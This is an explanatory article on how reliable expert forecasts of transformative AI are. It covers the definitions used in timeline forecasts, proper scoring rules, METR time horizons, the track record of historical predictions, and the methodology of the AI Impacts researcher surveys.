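# How reliable are expert forecasts of transformative AI between 2026 and 2040?

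## What a timeline forecast says and how it can be scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level. People make these forecasts by surveying researchers, running tournaments, extrapolating trends and guessing, and their answers differ widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on a standing panel in spring 2026 put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, at 2050. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, writing for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

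Part of that gap is real disagreement. Another part arises because the two groups are forecasting different events.

### Thresholds

Transformative AI is the highest of the thresholds commonly used in forecasts. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most people took it to mean something milder, the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion. To clarify the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The industrial revolution shows up on those charts as a far larger change than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The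 definition depends only on AI's effects on society and includes no test of what a machine can do.

AGI is defined by ability, and forecasters set different thresholds for it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition doesn't require physical skills such as wiring a house. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labor.

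Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which includes physical tasks such as wiring a house. Other respondents were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so either milestone could be reached without any employer replacing workers.

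The pooled 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though the two events look nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what accounts for it. One of their guesses is that people read FAOL as requiring adoption, despite the wording. That mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted, also describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

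Even surveys that use the same label can define it differently. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey, defined HLMI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than every task, so plotting old and new HLMI medians on one line compares different things.

The 2027 forecast is for something narrower than any of these, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from this difference in definition, because Lifland and colleagues also give a 35-65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and that is if anything a higher bar than the panel's AGI. HLMI also has an earlier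 median than the panel's AGI, even though it is harder in both scope and cost. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions drive only some of the disagreement, and that people in the same organization looking at the same data still end up far apart.

### Probabilities over dates

A full timeline forecast is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The median date is when that probability reaches 50%. The tails are the chance of a very early arrival and the chance of a very late one, or none at all. A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes because it leaves out the rest of the curve.

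Two forecasters can share a median of 2045 while one gives a 3% chance of arrival by 2030 and the other gives 25%. A government deciding what to prepare for this decade should treat those as different forecasts. In the researcher survey, the pooled forecast for HLMI had a median of 2047 but still gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027.

Analysts have to build a probability curve from the few points each survey respondent gives. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, for example the years by which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They fitted a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves that start at zero and rise) to each person's points, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. Because a gamma curve always rises towards 100%, the fitted forecasts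 leave no chance that the event never happens.

The 2026 panel forecast separately whether AGI would arrive before 2100 and when it would arrive if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would, and the median date in that case was 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), sometime between 2050 and 2065, the year the conditional chance reaches 75%. These estimates are rough because each figure is a median over many people's answers. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not puts the date some years too early.

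### Calibration and scores

Testing a forecaster's probabilities requires many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. The set of notes *Proper Scoring Rules* gives the example of snow, which should fall on 90% of the days when the forecast is 90%. If a forecaster is overconfident, events given a 90% probability might happen only 70% of the time, or the true dates might often fall outside the forecast ranges.

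Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. In a town where it snows one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of snow every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days it will snow. A useful forecast also needs sharpness, meaning probabilities close to 0 or 100%, or narrow ranges of dates. The aim is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

A scoring rule rates the accuracy of forecasts with a single number. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 25% scores 0.56. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 did worse than someone who gave that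 answer every time.

Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome makes the Brier score proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$, their expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. This is lowest at $p = q$, the only point where its slope, $2(p-q)$, is zero. If the difference were not squared, someone who believes 30% would get their best expected score by reporting zero.

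The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If an event happens, a forecast of 50% scores 0.69, 25% scores 1.39 and 10% scores 2.30. As the forecast falls further, the logarithmic score keeps rising, but the Brier score barely changes because it can never exceed 1. Going from 10% to 1% to 0.1% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 to 0.998. The logarithmic score rises from 2.30 to 4.61 to 6.91, and it is infinite at 0%.

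Four hypothetical forecasters face the same 100 questions. One favors neither side on any question, and the other three pick the likelier side every time and are each right on 90.

| Probability on the likelier side | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no view) | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 90% (calibrated) | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 99% (overconfident) | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% (very overconfident) | 0.100 | 0.69 |

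The most overconfident forecaster does nearly as well as the calibrated one under the Brier score, but no better than a coin flip under the logarithmic score. Which rule is right depends on how much a near-certain forecast that proves wrong would harm the person using it. The teaching chapter *Scoring Rules* likewise treats the logarithmic rule's sensitivity to small probabilities as good or bad depending on what one wants to reward. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes, so raw scores from the two sites are not comparable.

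Averages can also mislead about the cause of a bad score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, splits proper scores into parts for calibration and resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Luck also matters a lot in small samples. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten events 10% each should expect one of them to happen and to be penalized 0.81 for it. Questions about AI make this worse because their outcomes are correlated. If progress speeds up, a dozen questions about the same year can all resolve the same way, and a dozen misses are then closer to one or two independent ones.

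### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Many of the AI forecasting questions that do resolve are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A forecast that the best score will be above 80% at the end of the year, for example, can be clearly judged right or wrong. It is much less clear what the score means for real work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) list several problems in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The tasks are often artificial, and designers often pick ones that current models fail, which biases comparisons between models and people. Scores on one benchmark can't be converted into scores on another. Models also soon reach the top of the scale. Sarma and colleagues report that this often happens within two years of a benchmark's release, and that test questions leak into training data.

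Kwa's group works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and its alternative was to measure tasks in human time. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly software work, that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a trading simulator. Skilled professionals did most of the 170 against the clock. Each AI model then tried the tasks about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

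$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task, $t$ is the time a person needs for it, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

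A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours (it is usually several times faster than a person), or that it can do whatever an employee does in two hours. The people timed for the benchmark resemble new contractors, and when Kwa and colleagues compared times on some of METR's own coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long on benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index, so the exact ratios deserve little trust, but METR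 has also found that models do worse on messier tasks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

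Time-horizon forecasts are also hard to score once a model solves nearly every task in the suite, because too few unsolved tasks remain to estimate its horizon precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable, so a forecast of a 40-hour horizon by a given date may be impossible to score when the date arrives. A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

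### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

These scoring methods can't be applied to a forecast for 2035 until 2035. Sarma and colleagues write that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and ten years remain in that forecast period.

Forecasts for early dates can be scored sooner, but those scores are of little use for comparing forecasters. If 2027 ends without HLMI, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance by then scores 0.01, and one who gave it 1% scores 0.0001. That difference of about a hundredth of a point is almost no evidence about whose curve was better for the 2030s.

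The Forecasting Research Institute partly avoids the vagueness of the target by asking whether more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. This question is sure to have an answer, but the answer measures opinion, so forecasts of it must be worded carefully. On another question, the average answer was that 23% of panelists would say the world of 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario. In the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel, a reader objected that the institute had reported such shares simply as probabilities, and the institute changed its text.

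So the evidence for or against the long-range forecasts has to be indirect. One source is short-range questions, such as the panel's forecast of the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, which can be checked against METR's measurements within months. Someone might answer those well and still forecast poorly over decades, since a forecast for 2040 also depends on whether investment holds up and how fast firms adopt what the labs build. Older forecasts are another source, and there has been more time to check them, but the people who made them were judging earlier technology with less information.

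When a forecaster has no track record, readers can still check whether the forecast defines the event clearly, whether its inputs are measured or guessed, and how far the date moves when one assumption changes. A forecast can pass these checks and still be wrong, but failing them is a reason to doubt it before the predicted date arrives. For example, researchers' answers to two nearly identical questions differ by 69 years, so we can tell before 2047, the earlier of the two dates, that at least one of the answers is unreliable.

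## Dated predictions by named people, from 1957 to 2026

People have predicted dates for advances in AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made some of the first such predictions in a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the speech's four predictions. The best known was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept computers out. Simon also expected a computer to prove an important new mathematical theorem and to write music that critics would admire. He thought most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

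The deadline for all four was 1967. The chess prediction came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction has also come true, decades late. In 1965, a program's supposedly new proof in elementary geometry was one showpiece for it, but Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, traced the proof back to Pappus, around the year 300. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. He adds that it seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems that September, though full validation could take years. Whether the music and psychology predictions came true depends on which critics and which theories one counts. In a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon generously called all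 four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Simon also made one of the field's most quoted predictions, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates this to 1965, which would put the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many old forecasts, dates it to 1960, so the deadline was more likely 1980. Machines could not do all human work by either date, and they still can't. Muehlhauser also points out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services. Simon's forecast about employment was therefore much milder than the quotation suggests, but this doesn't change his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

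The most extreme early prediction may not be genuine. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years", so by 1978 at the latest. Other researchers told Darrach to allow 15 years. Minsky denied making the prediction, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the article. For example, Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher on the robot project complained that Darrach had described demonstrations that never happened. It is safer to judge Minsky by his own writing. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s without the problem being solved.

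In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine-driven science would come in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his date back 16 years and expected a machine far beyond human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years.

Most computer scientists were more cautious. In a 1972 survey reported by Muehlhauser, 27% of British and American researchers in or near the field expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The majority, who expected such machines within 50 years, were too early.

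### Dreyfus and chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known skeptic of the period. He wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and that Simon's deadline was only two years away. He divided intelligent activity into four areas, and thought digital computers could handle simple associations and simple formal problems such as checkers, but could not handle ordinary language or other informal activity at all. He considered chess "amenable to only a small extent", because a computer can't search every line of play, and choosing which lines to search requires a feel for the whole position. Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near", and that real progress in language or chess would need a new kind of computer, more like the brain.

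In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to a chess program. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had arranged the match and wrote about the result with great enjoyment in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Dreyfus replied that he had stated a fact about 1965, not made a prediction, which is fair for that one sentence. He also called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), so beating him proved little about strong play. But his claim about a nearby boundary was a forecast, and it was wrong. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and digital computers now handle ordinary language, which Dreyfus had classed as hopeless.

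Papert complained that Dreyfus judged all possible computers by the tiny machines of the first decade and never asked what one with a million times the capacity might do. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the programming methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons, and that Dreyfus meant those methods when he wrote "digital computer". That reading is charitable, since Papert quotes a later article in which Dreyfus ruled out the digital computer as such. Dreyfus was right that the existing programs would not lead to human-level AI, but he was too confident that other people would not invent better methods.

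### The 2012 collection of predictions

A few famous quotations can't show how well forecasters do in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger collection of 257 AI predictions, which Singularity Institute researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities.

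Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability if there was one, and the median expert's date if the source reported a group, so a whole survey could become one entry. When someone had given a date only for superintelligence or for partial AI, he used that date unadjusted. The data include his own 2007 guess that AI would arrive in 2207, classed as a non-expert prediction. He says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by it.

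Experts' predicted dates differed widely, some by 50 years. But many predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala labeled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that people were using the same poor reasoning in every decade.

The cluster is weaker evidence than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala call it weak because two thirds of the predictions fall outside it. The comparison with failed predictions is also skewed, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could count as failed, and that excludes nearly all the long-range ones. Predictions made in 2011 or 2012 for 16 to 25 years ahead fall between 2027 and 2037, so they are still open, and they look much more plausible now than they did then.

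Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a joke that AI researchers predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could compare the predicted date with the person's expected lifespan for 55 predictions. According to *AI timeline predictions*, they assumed a lifespan of 80 years, or the person's current age if that was higher. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the law were true, older people should also predict shorter waits. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of the same collection, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is effectively zero.

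The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person arrived at the date, and "expert authority" was one of the options. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation:

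| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts differ, and people working directly on AGI expect it soonest. We can't tell from this which group is more accurate.

Muehlhauser also objects that the collection draws on a narrow set of people. In a version with 65 individual forecasts, about 70% came from three sources: five of the earliest AI scientists, 18 futurists who mostly knew each other from 1990s mailing lists, and 23 people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People in such a group may give similar dates simply because they have talked to each other.

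### Company leaders since 2024

Recent claims about AI often have deadlines of a year or less, so they are quicker to check. Jessica Taylor's yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, checks such claims.

In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor judged the claim mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. In 2025 Musk predicted more confidently that superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure". This stronger claim extended his deadline by a year, to the end of 2026, which is less than a month away. AI now solves problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, but it does not beat people at everything.

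Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense" at the six-month deadline, September 2025, and rejected the number of lines as a measure. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether his claim has now come true depends on both.

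Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more guarded prediction in a January 2025 blog post. He wrote that during 2025 the first AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". By the end of the year some firms were using agents, especially for programming, so the first part came true if read loosely. The second part is doubtful. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with any AI assistance at the end of 2025, which was more than most forecasters expected but still small. Agents are now much more capable, but as of October 2026 Todd saw no large effects on GDP or employment, though effects on individual companies are hard to see in national figures.

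Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that events they predicted within six months took about six to 18 months. Amodei's claim roughly fits, since 18 months from March 2025 is September 2026. A 2024 prediction by Aidan McLau, an AI developer, also fits. He gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's "o-series" would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems nine months after the deadline.

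This is one person's summary of a period of unusually fast progress, and it provides no way to correct longer forecasts. Something that a company leader expects in three years could take nine if delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, or about four if they stay at around a year. Claims about the next six months aren't enough to determine which is right.

Taylor found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, which seems to contradict Todd's verdict. But she gathers striking predictions, and she warns that people who make them publicly tend to be those who expect the most. Many of the forecasts Todd used came from panels and surveys that asked everyone the same question. He also had evidence from most of 2026, and several things that had not happened by the end of 2025 happened soon afterwards.

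### Shane Legg's date

Unlike the others, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept the same forecast since about 2010, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Taylor quotes him saying in 2025 that this "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". According to Digg, in November 2026 Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

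Good moved his predicted date later as it approached, while Legg has kept his as the wait has shrunk from about 18 years to little more than one. Legg's original wait of about 18 years falls within the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala treated as a warning sign, so a forecast with a wait of that length can evidently be serious.

Legg's forecast still hasn't been proved right. If Minimal AGI arrives before 2028, his 65% probability will give him a Brier score of 0.12. If it doesn't, the score will be 0.42. A forecaster can get either score once by luck. People could also disagree about whether the forecast came true, because "minimal" may be an easier target than what Legg had in mind in 2010.

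### Incentives and memorable failures

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AI timelines* says that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though it grants that they want to promote their work and raise money. These incentives are a common explanation for optimistic dates. They can explain why leaders' errors tend to be early, but not why people with less to gain made larger errors in the other direction. Todd notes that in December 2024 the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was close to right.

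Simon and Minsky had no AI companies to promote either. As professors they did need research money, but the skeptics had commitments too. Papert quotes Dreyfus, a phenomenologist, as saying that highly intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing to phenomenologists". Someone's motive helps us guess which way they might lean, but it is a poor guide to whether they are wrong.

Another explanation is that we mostly hear about the failures. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a typical list, opens with Simon's chess and "any work" predictions, followed by Minsky's from 1967. Its compiler chose predictions because they failed, so the list can't be used to calculate a failure rate. (Other often-cited predictions, about radiologists or driverless cars, concern adoption as much as ability.) Lists like this leave out people such as the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 that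 the era of people and computers thinking together might last 10 years or 500. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that the researchers in the 1972 survey were apparently more pessimistic than the people who made six early public statements, and that the survey group was about ten times as large.

Published predictions are also skewed toward early dates before anyone compiles them into a list. People who expect AGI early are more likely to publish their predictions, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this moves the median earlier by less than a decade. Who enters the field has a larger effect, because people who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, this probably makes predictions too early by "roughly decades".

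But selection can't account for all the early errors. Simon made his four predictions together, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and he still missed badly on chess. The 1972 survey included everyone who answered, and 59% were too early. Selecting failures also doesn't explain why recent panels, which record every answer, underestimated AI. Selection can also make forecasters look better. Many people gave dates around 2010, and Legg's gets attention now partly because it is the one that looks good.

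Armstrong and Sotala offer a better explanation for the poor long-range record, which is that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts AI in 20 years gets no such feedback, but Todd did get some. In early 2025 he assumed that the recent speedup in AI progress might partly fade, and he misjudged how quickly low benchmark scores can climb. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of that year and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

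## The surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of researchers and counted every usable answer, so the survey is less selective than collections of famous predictions, which leave out most of the people who could have made one. The 2047 date for HLMI and the 2116 date for FAOL come from the 2023 round.

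Besides those two distant milestones, the survey covers dozens of narrower ones, such as folding laundry or proving a publishable theorem. The forecast dates for some of these have already passed, and AI has reached others early, so they are the best available test of how well this group forecasts.

### Who answered

In every round, Grace's group invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 it invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 people replied, about 21% of those contacted. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents the results. In 2022 the group contacted a random half of the authors from the same two conferences and got 738 replies, about 17%.

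The 2023 round added three conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found working email addresses for 18,459, and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts published it in 2026 under a title that ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but it could bias the results if people who expect AI soon are more likely to answer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tried to reduce that risk by describing the topic only vaguely in their invitations. They also offered $50 to 5% of the list. This group responded at a substantially higher rate than another 5% who got no offer, so they extended the reward to everyone. In the journal version of the paper, Korzekwa and the other organizers report that most groups of researchers responded at similar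 rates. The 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML also had views close to those of the full sample, so the longer invitation list probably didn't cause the earlier predicted dates that year.

These checks are useful but can't rule out bias. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply in every country and at every career stage, response rates would still look similar across groups. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have leaned toward alarmism. But that criticism was about the widely reported 5% chance of human extinction, and a bias on that question might not extend to the forecast dates.

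The mix of respondents affects the forecast dates. In 2023, people who earned their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than everyone else.

Some people also seem to have answered in a hurry. In 2023, 196 respondents (7%) gave impossible probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance that AI would reach a milestone within 20 years than within 10. Others typed a year such as 2033 where the form called for a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed the impossible answers and converted the calendar years. They also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but, as far as anyone knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting.

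The rounds from 2016 to 2023 produced these pooled dates:

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each question went to only some of the respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, while each narrower task got around 250 estimates. The figures also depend slightly on how the organizers clean the data. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported that year's HLMI date as 2059, and small changes to the code later moved it to 2060.

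### Two ways to ask for a date

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of a question about HLMI. Half named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Adamczewski shows that the two halves of the 2023 sample gave inconsistent forecasts. Respondents asked for a number of years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while those asked for a probability gave a median of only 30% for the same 20 years. Someone with a settled view that HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years would answer "20 years" to one version and "50%" to the other.

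Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held much the same views, so the wording is the only likely reason for the gap. The later statistical analysis can't have caused it, since these are the answers as people typed them.

Grace and colleagues turned the answers into probability curves. The curve for the group asked to choose a year reached 50% in 2040, 17 years away, while the curve for the group asked to choose a probability reached 50% in 2057, 34 years away. The organizers don't know which version of the question is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced 2047. Asking for a year had also produced earlier dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

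Milestones that arrive early are weak evidence that choosing years works better. That version of the question gives earlier dates, and any method that did so would have looked good on those milestones, even one based on bad reasoning.

The wording effect is larger than the 13-year move in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. But both rounds used both wordings, so the wording effect doesn't explain the move. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

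### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is about four times as large as the gap between the two wordings, and it is harder to justify.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI seems to imply FAOL, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The definitions slightly strengthen this argument, because HLMI requires machines that *can* do every task, while FAOL requires only that such machines *could be built* for every occupation. Yet the pooled forecast put FAOL later even at the 10% probability mark, in 2037 against 2027 for HLMI.

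The pooled forecast is inconsistent, but individual respondents may not be, since different people answered the two questions. However, the organizers assigned the questions at random, so many respondents would probably have given a much later date if asked the other question.

Grace and colleagues suggest several ways in which the questions might really differ. One is that an occupation could involve more than its individual tasks. A machine might beat a surgeon at cutting, stitching and reading scans but fail to run an operation that goes wrong. However, deciding what to do when an operation goes wrong is also a task, and HLMI covers every task. The explanation works only if respondents understood "task" more narrowly, in which case their HLMI date is for something easier than the definition describes.

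Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those who expected a war or a collapse could have given later dates for FAOL. But to account for most of a 69-year gap, they would have had to think such a disruption very likely.

The order of the questions more plausibly explains the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. This may have made them think harder about the obstacles, which would make the FAOL date the more considered answer, or it may have made them focus too much on one job that is unusually hard to automate. The survey data don't show which explanation is right, but people reading the HLMI date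 should know that a similar group gave a much later date after working through examples.

News reports usually give the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and leave out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace acknowledged this problem in 2022, describing the headline figure as "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers.

### From three answers to one curve

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each respondent's three points gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived within $t$ years:

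$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

$k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. Fitting the curve means choosing the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring it close to the three points.

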